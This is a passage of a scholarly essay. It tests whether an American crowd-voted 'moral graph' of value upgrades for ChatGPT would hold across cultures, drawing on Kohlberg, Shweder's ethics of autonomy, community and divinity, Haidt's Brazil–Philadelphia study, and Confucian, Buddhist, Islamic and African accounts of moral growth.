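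Han (2023), in *Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test*, looked for political bias in another way, by giving a 24-question version of the test to more than 1,400 students at a university in the southern United States. The questions worked in much the same way for Republicans and Democrats, and for evangelical Protestants and other religious groups. Among people at the same overall level of moral reasoning, no question noticeably favoured one group over another.

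That is reassuring about the individual questions, but it cannot rule out a bias that they all share. If a mathematics exam were written entirely in French, no question would look unusually hard for English speakers when compared with other pupils who had the same total, because the language would handicap them equally on every question. Han's method would likewise miss a liberal bias if Stage 5 reasoning is liberal by definition.

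### Is the highest stage just liberalism?

The anthropologist Richard Shweder made that charge in "Liberalism as Destiny", his 1982 review of Kohlberg's work. Stage 6 treats people as separate individuals with equal claims, whose places in a family or society are interchangeable. Shweder thought that a rational person could start from other premises, such as the duties of a particular role, and reason just as well. He later looked for moralities of this kind in India.

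Kohlberg, Levine and Hewer answered their critics in *Moral Stages* (1983). They admitted they had not shown that people naturally reach Stage 6, and kept it only as a theoretical end point. They also said the stages should not be used to rank cultures or measure anyone's moral worth. But they thought that every society has to settle conflicting claims, and that some ways of doing so are fairer than others. Someone who thinks slavery is wrong everywhere has to agree that some ways are fairer, whatever they think of Stage 6.

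Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) went further in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, replacing the top stages with a broader kind of "postconventional" thinking. It requires people to base obligations on ideals that others can share and criticise, and the views of conservative, communitarian and libertarian philosophers count as well as those of Rawls. Langbert (2010), in *Moral Maturity or Rigid Ideology?*, still objects that the approach in effect ranks Kant and Mill as more mature than Hume or Aristotle.

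The broader definition answers the charge that only liberals can reach the highest level, but it leaves out many religious believers. Rest and colleagues exclude norms that people attribute to God's will and place beyond human scrutiny. Appeals to God's will belong to the level below, along with appeals to law and established practice, while Rest and colleagues list "enhancing people's self-actualization" as a postconventional ideal.

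Under Rest's definition, the Christian participant who wanted ChatGPT to tell a girl what Jesus would want probably belongs at the lower level, and a believer who spoke of growing through faith could reach the higher one. The American crowd similarly judged "Faith-anchored Personal Growth" wiser than "Religious Adherence". The participants weren't using Rest's definition, so the two results are separate, but both may come from how educated Americans think about authority.

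### From a scoring manual to a vote

Kohlberg decided which reasons were more mature before his scorers read an interview. If every villager in Kenya had preferred Stage 3 to Stage 5, his manual would still have ranked Stage 5 higher. The arrows in the moral graph get their direction from participants' votes, so a crowd that preferred obedience to self-expression could reverse one, provided that GPT-4 generated a story in that direction. The complaint that a liberal theorist put his own philosophy at the top therefore doesn't, in its original form, apply to the graph. A critic would have to show that the crowd, the stories or the definition of "wiser" favours liberal values.

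Kohlberg's method could rate a conservative or a villager as less developed across the whole of morality. The graph compares values within a context and doesn't score people, so a person whose value loses in one context may hold the winning value in another.

The criticism of Kohlberg's interviews does apply to GPT-4's. Rest and colleagues point out that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like Rawls in his reports, while those of Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who thought Kohlberg had neglected care and relationships, sounded like feminists. GPT-4 had more influence than either psychologist because it wrote the cards as well as asking the questions. The kibbutz member's answer was about how a community should distribute medicine, so it might have fared no better with a chatbot that asks for a personal story.

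The Defining Issues Test also has a safeguard that the trial lacked. It includes some impressive-sounding statements that mean nothing, and researchers discard the answers of people who rank too many of them highly. Adding a few transition stories in which the narrator talks about growth but learns nothing would show how many participants were voting based on tone.

Evidence from other countries supports some possible arrows more than others. A move from self-interest to concern for other people or for society's rules, such as the Christian participant's move from self-concern to obedience, resembles the part of Kohlberg's sequence that appeared almost everywhere. A move from following a rule to judging it for oneself resembles the step that was rare everywhere and absent from the villages. The arrow from religious adherence to personal growth is closer to that step. The arrow from discipline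 to curiosity doesn't fit the stages because it concerns what motivates people, so Kohlberg's evidence gives little reason to expect people in other countries to agree or disagree with it.

Kohlberg also had a reason to expect the same sequence everywhere. He thought each stage solved problems the previous one could not, and that people in any society would run into those problems. The moral graph has no such theory behind it. Its designers can accept whatever arrows a crowd draws, so they don't have to defend a Stage 6. But their hope for one model that people around the world consider wise still depends on different crowds drawing compatible arrows.

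## Autonomy, community and divinity: moral judgment in Bhubaneswar and Chicago

Shweder thought that Kohlberg had mistaken liberalism for maturity, and he looked for people who reasoned from other premises. He worked in Bhubaneswar, a temple town in the eastern Indian state then called Orissa, and compared its people with those of Hyde Park, the neighbourhood around the University of Chicago. *Culture and moral development* (Shweder, 2012) calls the town orthodox and the neighbourhood secular. It is the online edition of a study that Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller first published in 1987.

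The team held about 600 interviews with men, women and children aged five to thirteen. The Indian participants came from Brahman families, at the top of the caste order, and "Untouchable" families, at the bottom. The American participants came from Jewish and Christian families.

### The 39 cases

The interviewers described 39 short cases and asked whether someone in each had done wrong. They also asked whether the act would still be wrong if it happened in another country or if most people wanted to change the rule.

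Indians and Americans agreed about some cases. Both thought it wrong for a man to kick a dog sleeping on the road, and for a father to promise his son a pen for doing well in an exam and then give him nothing.

The two groups made opposite judgments about other cases. In one, a young wife goes to the cinema alone without telling her husband. He warns her that he will beat her if she does it again, and when she does, he beats her black and blue. Americans condemned the husband, while most people in Bhubaneswar thought he had acted acceptably. Americans also objected when a son took most of his dead father's property and left his sister little, and the Indians did not. People in Bhubaneswar thought it wrong for a man of 25 to call his father by his first name, or for a widow to eat fish two or three times a week, but Americans saw nothing wrong with either. Brahman children judged it one of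 the worst acts on the list for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father died.

Shweder and his colleagues explained the judgment about the beating by comparing the household to an army, where an officer may punish a private who leaves the base without permission. The comparison helps an outsider follow the reasoning, but it doesn't justify the beating.

The main result, as summarised by Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, was that all the Indian groups treated rules about food, clothing and the roles of men and women as obligations for everyone, while Americans regarded some of them as local conventions. By the age of about ten, children already judged much as the adults around them did. Indian adults were not moving away from respect for such rules, as we would expect if it were an early stage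 that people outgrow.

### How Shweder arrived at three ethics

In a 1997 chapter, Shweder and three colleagues went back to the reasons that people in Bhubaneswar had given. They sorted the reasons by theme and found three groups of themes that tended to occur together, which they called the ethics of autonomy, community and divinity. Each ethic is based on a different idea of what a person is.

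In the ethics of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences, and morality protects people from harm and safeguards their choices. The father who broke his promise about the pen wronged his son under this ethic.

In the ethics of community, a person holds a role in a larger group, such as a family or caste, and has the duties that come with that role. A son who calls his father by his first name fails in his duty as a son, even though he hurts nobody in any obvious way.

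In the ethics of divinity, a person is a spiritual being who should stay pure and avoid degradation. One of the 39 cases is about a woman who cooks without changing her clothes after defecating. An American might worry about germs, but people in Bhubaneswar also thought the kitchen should be ritually clean.

Shweder claimed that cultures develop the three ethics to different degrees, and that the secular West has concentrated on autonomy. The ethics don't each belong to one country. People in Bhubaneswar used all three, and divinity also appears in the Old Testament, which has long passages on purity in food and sex.

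Each ethic also suggests its own idea of growth. In the ethic of autonomy, a person might gain more control over their life; in community, become a better daughter or elder; and in divinity, become purer. All of these could make a transition story, but the interview questions in the American trial are about what someone finds meaningful in their own choices, so they best suit stories about gaining control.

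### Does a widow who eats fish harm anyone?

In 1987, Elliot Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that Shweder had mistaken a difference in factual beliefs for a difference in morality. Turiel had argued that people everywhere, from early childhood, distinguish moral rules, which concern harm, rights and justice, from conventions such as school uniforms.

Their best example is the widow who eats fish. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, so a widow who ate it would act on her desires and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans who thought the same about fish and spirits might condemn her too, since they agree that people shouldn't wrong their spouses. They might also condemn a son for getting a haircut in the days after his father's death if they believed that his conduct then affects what happens to his father's soul.

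Turiel and his colleagues also distrusted Shweder's questions, because Americans in their own studies had treated far more rules as conventions than Shweder's Americans did. Different questions might have led people in India to talk more about convention as well.

This reply matters for value upgrades. Suppose a story describes a widow who used to follow the rules about food and has learned to trust her own appetite. A reader in Chicago might say she became wiser, while a reader in Bhubaneswar might say she has hurt her husband without knowing it. The direction of the upgrade would then reverse between the two cities, even if both readers cared equally about husbands and wives.

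Researchers could look for such cases by adding a sentence to the story that asks readers to suppose that fish has no effect on desire and that the dead cannot be offended. Whether readers in Bhubaneswar still objected to the change would show whether the original disagreement was only about facts or also about values.

The method works well when someone can settle the facts. Klingefjord and colleagues explain the discipline arrow by saying that curiosity leads to achievement more effectively. This is partly a prediction about children, and a school could test it. But no experiment can show whether a dead man's spirit takes offence. Asking what an equally informed crowd elsewhere would say doesn't help here, because nobody can make Chicago and Bhubaneswar equally informed about spirits without first deciding which of them is right.

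The moral graph could deal with some of these cases by including beliefs in its contexts. One arrow could apply "when a widow believes that her husband's spirit can be hurt" and another "when she does not". Both crowds might accept both arrows, and a chatbot would then need to find out what the user believes before giving advice. But the graph would no longer show which belief a wise person holds.

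### Flags, dogs and social class

Haidt, Koller and Dias designed their study to answer Turiel. They wrote victimless stories that would feel wrong to people in both Brazil and the United States, and explicitly asked participants whether anyone was hurt.

In one story, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. In another, a car kills a family's dog outside their house, and the family cooks and eats it. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, then is too busy to go. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. In another story, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

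The researchers interviewed 180 adults and 180 children in three cities: Recife, in Brazil's poor north-east, Porto Alegre, in its richer south, and Philadelphia. In each city, half the adults were university students and half were poorer people with less schooling. The researchers recruited the poorer Philadelphians outside a McDonald's near the University of Pennsylvania. The figures below are averages for adults over the five stories.

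| Adults | Would be bothered to see it | Would stop or punish it | Think it wrong in any country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 61% | 63% | 70% |
| Recife, students | 50% | 35% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 63% | 57% | 64% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 44% | 34% | 29% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 73% | 63% | 63% |
| Philadelphia, students | 65% | 19% | 14% |

In the last two columns, class made much more difference than country. Students in Philadelphia differed from students in Recife by 12 percentage points on whether the acts were wrong everywhere, and from poorer people in their own city by 49. The overall difference between the cities on that question was statistically significant only when Haidt and colleagues excluded answers from anyone who saw harm in the story or wasn't bothered by it. The cities did not differ significantly overall on whether to stop or punish the person,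 with or without those answers. But Philadelphians were significantly more likely to be bothered than people in either Brazilian city.

The six groups did not differ significantly in how often they thought someone was harmed, and in 87% of cases people named no victim other than the person who acted. At least for these stories, this is good but not conclusive evidence against explaining everything by beliefs about harm. Most adults saw some possible harm in the kissing story, and the psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues argued in 2014 that people perceive victims almost automatically when an act feels wrong, so a direct question may miss some of the harm they have in mind. The study also didn't cover the fish example from Bhubaneswar, where the belief in harm was explicit.

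Students may also dislike criticising other countries. Only half of the Recife students said it was wrong everywhere for a girl to push a boy off a swing and hurt him, compared with 83% of the poorer adults there. So part of the gap in the last column is not specific to the harmless stories. But students were about as willing as poorer people, or slightly more so, to have the girl stopped or punished, and much less willing to interfere in the harmless stories. The class difference is therefore real, though perhaps smaller than the last column suggests.

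Race and religion differed along with class in Philadelphia, where all the students were white and the poorer adults were black and mostly Baptist. Those differences can't fully explain the gap, because it was still 35 points in Porto Alegre, where everyone in the groups was white and almost everyone was Catholic.

The Philadelphia students were slightly more likely than the poorer adults in Recife to be bothered, but they had apparently learned that this was no reason to interfere. Many educated Americans would call this maturity, while someone interviewed outside the McDonald's might say that the students had learned to ignore their conscience.

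These results also bear on who took part in the American trial. Suppose the two Philadelphia groups voted together on whether acts like these are wrong everywhere, with each group splitting as it did on average. Yes would win only if students made up about a quarter of the crowd or less. The trial did not match its participants to the country by income or education, and people who take online studies tend to have more education than average. *OpenAI x DFT* says the team hoped to run a test across income levels soon. On this evidence, that test could matter as much as one in another country and would be much cheaper.

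### How the three ethics change with age

A difference between adults does not show how people's moral thinking develops with age. Lene Jensen, an American psychologist, has studied that development by asking people of different ages to explain their moral judgments and counting how often they use each ethic.

Jensen proposed that moral reasoning develops in a general pattern that each culture modifies. Children everywhere talk early about harm and about what they want, and these reasons remain common throughout life. Reasons based on community increase as a child's world expands from the family to friends, school and society. The use of reasons based on divinity depends most on upbringing. Where people think of God in abstract terms, these reasons are rare in childhood and become common only in adolescence. Children may use them earlier if gods are part of their daily routine, as in a Hindu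 household that washes and feeds their images.

Jensen expected American religious liberals and conservatives to reason similarly at first and diverge as they grew up. Liberals would keep appealing to autonomy, appeal more to community and rarely mention divinity. Conservatives would appeal to divinity much more in adolescence and appeal less to autonomy. In 2016, she and Jessica McKenzie reported interviews with 120 evangelical and mainline Protestants, from children to adults, that broadly supported the prediction about divinity.

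If this is right, Americans already have at least two directions of growth. A conservative Protestant who matures as her church expects puts less weight on what she wants and more on what God wants. The Christian participant in the trial described her own life this way. The arrow from religious adherence to personal growth points in roughly the opposite direction.

Jensen's work doesn't show that either path leads to wisdom, since people can get worse as they get older. Comparing age groups also has a weakness, because teenagers who lose their faith often leave their church and so won't be among the evangelical adults whom researchers interview later. Divinity could appear to rise with age partly because the people for whom it fell have left. Following the same children into adulthood, wherever they ended up, would show how much of the apparent rise comes from people changing and how much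 from people leaving.

Researchers have also applied the scheme well beyond Bhubaneswar. Jensen's *Moral Development in a Global World* collects later research, including one chapter on young adults in five countries and another on how the ethics occur together in Hmong and American evangelical families. People often use two ethics in one argument, so anyone who sorts values into the three groups should allow for mixtures.

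### Which ethic won in the American trial?

Shweder's scheme offers a rough test of the moral graph. If the American crowd favours autonomy, the values it judges wiser should rely on autonomy more than the values they displaced.

The table applies the scheme to the values that the trial's two publications describe in words. A value counts as autonomy if it directs attention to a person's own choices, feelings or understanding, as community if it concerns duties, roles or ties to others, and as divinity if it concerns God or the sacred. The table leaves out the two winning cards for each question that the paper's appendix shows as pictures, though some of these may duplicate values in the table.

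| Displaced value | Ethic | Winning value | Ethic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious Adherence | Divinity, some community | Faith-anchored Personal Growth | Divinity and autonomy |
| Inspiring Discipline | Autonomy | Igniting Curiosity | Autonomy |
| Following one's intuition | Autonomy | Engaging with one's confusion | Autonomy |
| Listing viewpoints | Autonomy | Putting one's understanding into words | Autonomy |
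| Listing viewpoints | Autonomy | Finding mentors or exploring options | Autonomy and community |
| Finding mentors or exploring options | Autonomy and community | Thinking critically | Autonomy |
| Not reported | – | Informed Autonomy | Autonomy |

Five of the seven winners rely on autonomy alone, and none relies on community or divinity alone. But most of the losers, on the left-hand side, rely on autonomy too, so this isn't clear evidence of bias. Only three arrows change the mix of ethics, two towards autonomy and one towards community, which is too few to conclude anything about the voters.

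The table is more useful for understanding what happened before the vote. Community and divinity hardly appear on either side, although the trial's questions included a disobedient son and a Christian considering an abortion. A conservative Hindu or Baptist would expect these questions to bring up duty to parents and the sacredness of life. Perhaps participants seldom mentioned such things, or perhaps the chatbot turned them into something else, as it did in the one complete interview the team published. We could distinguish these explanations by coding people's first answers as well as their finished cards.

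Klingefjord and colleagues use the value "Informed Autonomy" to argue that the graph recognises expertise. The 60 interviews with their experts, people who had had or considered an abortion, produced 20 different values. "Informed Autonomy" came up in only 22% of these interviews, or about 13.

The choice of experts also fits the ethic of autonomy better than the other two. If abortion is mainly a decision a woman has to make, then women who have faced it know most about it. Someone who thinks in terms of community might also want to hear from grandmothers who have helped to raise children after unplanned pregnancies, and someone who thinks in terms of divinity might ask a priest. Even the experts, as the team defined them, disagreed about more than emphasis. The Christian participant, who probably counted as an expert because of her pregnancy scare in college, wanted ChatGPT to tell the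 girl not to have an abortion.

A person can also support an autonomy value for reasons from another ethic. A Brahman father might want ChatGPT to inform his daughter and leave the decision to her because he thinks a machine has no place in the family and no right to instruct her. His reason is about roles, but his card could still resemble "Informed Autonomy". The scheme classifies what people say a chatbot should attend to, which may differ from how they think a daughter should decide.

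The table is only an illustration. It covers six of about 100 arrows, and Klingefjord and colleagues chose most of these examples to explain their method. For some values there was only a title or a sentence to go on. A proper study would have at least two people independently code all 85 values, and would then check how far they agreed beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

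κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement would matter here because one label is so common. Suppose each coder puts 80% of cards under autonomy, 10% under community and 10% under divinity. Two coders who labelled cards at random in those proportions would agree 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). If real coders agreed on 85% of cards, kappa would be only (0.85 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or about 0.56, which is moderate agreement.

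At least one of the coders should come from somewhere like Bhubaneswar. The instruction on the discipline card is for ChatGPT to look for role models, and the table counts this as autonomy because the card presents them as a means to personal achievement. A coder who grew up greeting teachers by touching their feet might think of a role model as someone a pupil owes respect, and put the card under community. The arrow from discipline to curiosity would then go from community to autonomy, and the count of arrows towards autonomy would rise from two out of three to three out of four.

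## Moral growth in Confucian, Buddhist, Islamic and African thought

Shweder's three ethics sort the reasons people give for moral judgments, but they don't describe how a person should improve over a lifetime. An arrow in the moral graph is a claim about improvement. Confucian, Buddhist, Muslim and African thinkers have all argued about what moral growth is, so their work gives another way to test whether the American arrows would point the same way elsewhere.

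These thinkers' writings can show what reasons someone raised on them might have for accepting or refusing an arrow. But philosophers and saints are not a sample of the public, and few people in China today model their lives on Confucius. None of these thinkers judged a transition story, so any verdict attributed to them is an inference from what they wrote on related subjects.

### Confucius at seventy

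The *Analects* is a collection of sayings that followers of Confucius compiled over two or three centuries, beginning soon after his death in 479 BCE. In one, he sums up his life in six stages. At 15 he set his heart on learning, and at 30 he took his stand. At 40 he was free of confusion, at 50 he knew what Heaven commanded, and at 60 he could hear it "with a compliant ear". At 70 he could follow the desires of his heart without overstepping the bounds. Eno (2015), in *The Analects of Confucius*, thinks later followers probably added the passage, but that it reflects how they saw their founder.

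By the last stage, the old man has spent 55 years changing his desires until they no longer conflict with the bounds. He can do what he wants, which sounds like a modern ideal of authenticity, but the bounds still apply.

Much of that work consisted of ritual, or *li*, which covered funerals, state sacrifices, table manners and how to greet a guest. Confucius said that a man without *ren*, or humaneness, could do nothing with ritual, and that grief should guide mourners more than the funeral regulations. He also said that sons who feed their parents without respecting them do no more than people do for dogs and horses. Yet he thought that good impulses go wrong without ritual, so that a brave person causes chaos and a straightforward one gives offence.

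These sayings leave it unclear how ritual could make people respectful. If ritual expresses respect that a person already feels, it can't be the source of that respect, and it is hard to see how bowing would produce respect in someone who feels none. Wong (2015), in *Early Confucian Philosophy and the Development of Compassion*, finds both ideas in the *Analects*, which compares self-improvement sometimes to adding colour to plain silk and sometimes to carving bone or cutting jade. He thinks both comparisons are right because people start with a natural concern for others, which ritual can refine, and a wish for admiration, which it has to restrain.

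The two most important early followers of Confucius explained moral growth differently. Mencius, in the fourth century BCE, said that everyone is born with four "sprouts" of virtue: feelings of compassion, shame, respect, and approval or disapproval. He told a king who had spared a frightened ox from slaughter that he already felt compassion and needed to extend it to his subjects, who were suffering from his wars and taxes. Xunzi, a century later, thought that people who follow the desires they were born with end up fighting and robbing. He said that any goodness people have is "artifice", which they acquire from teachers and from rituals that ancient sages devised.

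According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*, Mencius and Xunzi disagreed less than this suggests, because they used the word for human nature differently. Mencius meant the condition people reach if they develop properly, and Xunzi meant what they have at birth. Both believed that anyone could become good through effort. But Mencius looked for guidance mainly within, though he also valued ritual, while Xunzi thought people had to look outside themselves.

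That is close to the difference between the American cards on personal growth and religious adherence. A trial in China could therefore divide Confucians among themselves even without Western influence.

### The monk who could not keep 150 rules

Buddhist monks in the Buddha's time recited a code of more than 150 rules every fortnight. In *The Vajjian Monk*, a discourse in the Theravada scriptures, a monk tells the Buddha that he can't train under so many rules. When the Buddha asks if he could manage three trainings instead, in heightened virtue, mind and discernment, the monk says yes.

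The programme of personal growth that the monk accepted still required him to keep the monastic code. *Trainings (1)* defines the training in virtue as living by the code and "seeing danger in the slightest fault", and in *One in Training* the Buddha says that the three trainings cover all the rules. The monk now knew what the code was for. Good conduct leaves the mind calm enough for deep concentration, and a concentrated mind can see clearly how suffering arises and ends. The Buddha was also lenient about small failures, and held that a monk who breaks a minor rule and makes amends can still be fully accomplished in virtue.

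Someone who completes the trainings is an arahant, a person who is free of greed, hatred and delusion and no longer thinks in terms of "I am". The Buddha taught that what people call the self consists of changing processes: the body, feelings, perceptions, mental habits and consciousness. Since nobody can make these stay as they wish, he thought it a mistake to regard them as "me" or "mine". This makes "finding yourself" an odd description of Buddhist progress, although Buddhists do speak of developing the mind.

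Buddhists disagree about the goal of practice and about the teaching of non-self. Mahayana Buddhists admire the bodhisattva, who sets out to become a buddha for the sake of all beings, and some have thought the arahant's aim too narrow. According to Access to Insight, a website of Theravada texts, the two ideals have been a source of contention for centuries. One ancient school taught that there is a real person, neither identical to the mental and physical processes nor separate from them. Its rivals accused it of bringing the self back under another name.

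The *Kalama Sutta* is the Buddhist discourse that modern readers quote most often on judging for oneself. In it, the people of the town of Kesaputta complain to the Buddha that every visiting teacher praises his own doctrine and attacks everyone else's. The Buddha tells them not to rely on tradition or scripture, or on the thought that "this contemplative is our teacher". He says they should abandon greed, for example, when they know for themselves that it causes harm.

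The Buddha's list of things not to rely on also includes logical conjecture, inference and analogy, and his test asks whether the wise would criticise a quality, so the passage is less like the American moral graph than it seems to be out of context. Thanissaro Bhikkhu explains in *Kalama Sutta* that people must try out a belief in practice and then check their results against the experience of the wise, in case their own understanding is biased. Bhikkhu Bodhi objects in *A Look at the Kalama Sutta* to treating the discourse as "a freethinker's kit to truth". Both men are American monks, so a Western upbringing doesn't determine how someone reads the text.

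Nyanayakkara, in *How Free is Freedom of Thought*, says that Western scholars made the discourse famous as a "Charter of Free Inquiry" and that Buddhist scholars with Western training took up the idea. According to a note in dhamma.gift's *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, the Buddha doesn't ask the townspeople to judge for themselves in the Chinese version, but tells them what he knows by direct experience. The note suggests that an editor may have changed the Chinese text once Buddhists had come to regard the Buddha as an unquestionable authority. Whether or not the Chinese text was changed, a Buddhist who votes for the more independent value today may be drawing on a modern and partly Western reading of an ancient text.

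### Al-Ghazali and the soul that blames itself

In 1095, Abu Hamid al-Ghazali, a celebrated professor in Baghdad, became unable to speak to his students. He wrote in his autobiography, *Deliverance from Error*, that he had examined his reasons for teaching and found that he wanted fame. After months of hesitation he left his post and spent years in retreat, following the practices of the Sufis, Islam's mystics. His account is a real transition story in which the narrator gives up worldly success for the sake of God.

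Muslim writers later described this kind of change with three phrases from separate verses of the Qur'an: the soul that commands evil, the soul that blames itself, and the soul at peace, which God calls back to himself. The phrases don't form a sequence in the Qur'an, but many Sufis arranged them as one, and some orders later extended it to seven stages.

In this scheme, a person who feels guilty about an act has progressed further than one who did it without a second thought, but is not yet at peace. When the Christian participant in the American trial confessed to past selfishness, the chatbot offered sympathy, whereas al-Ghazali would have paid more attention to the confession itself.

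In *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, al-Ghazali explains how to change one's character through action. A miser should give money away, however much it hurts, until generosity comes naturally. The Arabic word for this purification, *tazkiya*, comes from a root that also means growth. Islam therefore did not import the idea of spiritual growth from the West, but here growth includes removing what is wrong with the soul.

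Muslim theologians disagreed about whether people can recognise goodness without revelation. The Mu'tazilites, a school that began in Basra in the eighth century, held that anyone can see by reason that injustice is wrong, and that God commands justice because it is good. The Ash'arites, who became far more influential among Sunni Muslims, replied that acts are right or wrong because God commands or forbids them. A third school, the Maturidis, gave reason a larger role than the Ash'arites did but still relied on revelation for many of people's duties.

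A traditional story explains why al-Ash'ari, the founder of the Ash'arite school, left the Mu'tazilites. He asked his teacher about three brothers, one who died pious, one who died wicked and one who died as a child. The pious brother gets a higher place in heaven than the child, who complains that God should have let him live long enough to earn the same place. God answers that the child would have grown up wicked, so an early death was best for him. The wicked brother then asks why God didn't kill him as a child too. The teacher had no answer, and the story suggests that human ideas of fairness can't explain what God does.

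One Mu'tazilite argument was that somebody who could gain the same thing by lying or by telling the truth would choose the truth, even without any religion. Al-Ghazali, an Ash'arite, attributed this choice to a learned association. He argued that people hear from childhood that lying is bad and still avoid it when the reason is missing, just as a man bitten by a snake shrinks from a speckled rope.

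Much the same doubt applies to the American vote. Al-Ghazali could accept that 500 people sincerely felt a narrator had become wiser and still attribute the feeling to their upbringing. In his autobiography, he recalls noticing that Christian children grew up to be Christians, Jewish children Jews and Muslim children Muslims, which made him dissatisfied with his own merely inherited beliefs.

### Becoming a person in African philosophy

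Africa has well over a thousand languages, and most Africans are Christians or Muslims, so no philosopher speaks for the whole continent. A trial in Nigeria would include many people who learned more about moral growth from the Bible or the Qur'an than from any indigenous tradition. Philosophers who write about "African" personhood usually start from the ideas of particular peoples and generalise from them, some more cautiously than others.

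In a 1984 essay, the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti made the bold generalisation that in African thought a newborn is human but not yet fully a person. People become persons gradually, through rites such as naming and initiation and by taking on duties to others. Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher and his best-known critic, quotes him as saying that "it is the community which defines the person as person". *The arc of personhood* explains that Menkiti also defended the belief that ancestors go on existing in this world, so in his view growth can continue after death.

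Kenneth Kaunda, the first president of Zambia, once praised Margaret Thatcher, the former British prime minister, as "truly a person". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person*, he explained that personhood is something to achieve, and that a higher achievement deserves more credit. So speakers can also apply the judgment to people outside their own society.

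Gyekye thought Menkiti had gone too far. On Gyekye's "moderate" view, people are persons from birth because they can reason and choose, and a community helps them use those abilities but does not create the abilities. When speakers of Akan, a language of Ghana, say that a cruel man is not a person, they are condemning his character. *Communitarianism in African Thought* makes a related objection, that Menkiti confuses being a person with being an impressive one. Menkiti's view also has the troubling consequence that people with severe mental disabilities may never count as persons, because they may never be able to take on the duties he describes.

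This dispute is partly about words, since Menkiti uses "person" as a term of praise and Gyekye uses it for a status that everyone has. But they also disagree about what an individual may do. Gyekye insists that people can step back from their community's practices and criticise them, and he gives individual rights a firmer place than Menkiti does.

In southern Africa, the equivalent idea is *ubuntu*, often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. *African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals* warns that ubuntu and African communalism are closely related but not identical. In 2007 Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher working in South Africa, tried to turn ubuntu into a principle that philosophers could test. He proposed, roughly, that acts are right if they promote harmony and wrong if they fail to. He defined harmony as sharing a way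 of life and caring about one another's wellbeing.

Metz rejected another reading, on which the point of ubuntu is to develop one's own personhood. He argued that a neighbour's need should be reason enough to help, and that "because it will make you a better person" is the wrong reason. Mogobe Ramose, a South African philosopher, objected to Metz's whole project that year and questioned whether ubuntu needed a single basic principle of the kind that European theorists look for.

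### Would they choose curiosity over discipline?

The table shows how six thinkers would probably judge the two American arrows. "Endorse" means the thinker would see the change as a gain in wisdom, "reverse" means they would see the opposite change as a gain, and "reject" means they would deny that either value replaces the other.

| Thinker | Discipline to curiosity | Religious adherence to personal growth |
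|---|---|---|
| Mencius | Endorse | Endorse, if growth includes ritual |
| Xunzi | Reverse | Reverse |
| The Buddha | Reject | Endorse in part |
| Al-Ghazali | Endorse for a child, as a first step | Reject |
| Menkiti | Reject | Reverse |
| Gyekye | Reject | Reject |

The arrow from discipline to curiosity has good support in the *Analects*. Confucius says that loving something is better than knowing it, and taking joy in it is better still. He describes himself as forgetting to eat when he is deep in thought and not noticing old age coming. He helped only students who were already struggling to work something out. Klingefjord and colleagues show that GPT-4, while preparing the astronomy story, wrote that people can find role models in curiosity as well as in discipline, and Confucius would be an excellent role model for curiosity.

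But Confucius was curious mainly about how to live. Eno thinks that the "it" people should love and enjoy is probably the Way, the pattern of conduct that Confucius believed the ancient sages had followed. The curiosity card favours any passion a user has, but Confucius was less indulgent. When he found his student Zai Wo asleep in the daytime, he said that you can't carve rotten wood. He might have said something similar about a boy who spends all his time at the computer.

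Mencius would be kinder to the boy. He told a story about a farmer who pulled on his young plants because he worried they were growing too slowly. The plants withered. A parent who forces a child to study may do similar damage, though Mencius also criticised farmers who didn't weed. Xunzi compared people to warped wood that a carpenter has to steam and press straight. He would see the narrator's exhaustion as a sign that the training wasn't finished, and would think it foolish to stop.

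A Buddhist discourse describes a similarly exhausted person, a monk called Sona, who walks up and down in meditation until his feet bleed and then thinks of going home to enjoy his family's wealth. The Buddha knows that Sona used to play the lute and asks him how it sounded when the strings were too tight and when they were too loose. He advises Sona to avoid the same extremes in his effort. He doesn't suggest that Sona find something more interesting to do, so the story supports neither curiosity nor discipline as a replacement for the other.

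Al-Ghazali comes closest to giving advice about the ten-year-old. He wrote that children should be allowed to play after school, because constant study deadens the heart and makes a child look for ways to escape. He also wrote that a teacher can draw a boy into learning by promising him a ball game, then fine clothes, then status, and finally the life to come. This is more generous to a child's interests than many American parents would expect from a medieval theologian, but al-Ghazali uses those interests to lead the child to better desires, and he still expects the adult to discipline his appetites.

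Several of these thinkers had opinions about the narrator's hobby. Xunzi thought people should study the sky to learn the regular course of the seasons, which helps them plant crops, but should not waste time trying to understand Heaven itself. The Buddha refused to say whether the universe is eternal or infinite. He compared a man who insisted on knowing to someone shot with a poisoned arrow who won't let the doctor remove it until he learns who shot him and with what kind of bow. Al-Ghazali defended the astronomers' explanation of eclipses against pious Muslims who denied it, but he worried that students impressed by mathematics would trust philosophers about God as well.

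All three thought that someone should ask what a given piece of knowledge is for, though none was against knowledge itself. That question appears in neither the story nor the curiosity card. An American reader could also raise it, and many parents would.

Menkiti and Gyekye would probably find the comparison irrelevant, because both cards are about an individual's sense of achievement, whereas in their accounts a child grows up by learning what he owes to others. Metz might notice that the narrator's enthusiasm began in a conversation with a friend, and that the narrator is reading alone by the end of the story. On his principle, the friendship matters more morally than the hours of reading. He would hardly object to astronomy, but he would call it a gain in wisdom only once it benefited someone else.

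### Growing beyond rules or growing into them

The crowd's judgment that personal growth is wiser than religious adherence should find more support in other cultures than critics of therapeutic culture might expect. Confucius despised ritual without feeling. Buddhist texts list clinging to rules and observances among the attachments a person loses at the first stage of awakening. Al-Ghazali wrote at length about worshippers whose bodies pray while their minds are on business, and he called the heart's attention the spirit of prayer. If "religious adherence" means obeying out of fear or for show, leaving it behind would count as growth in all three traditions.

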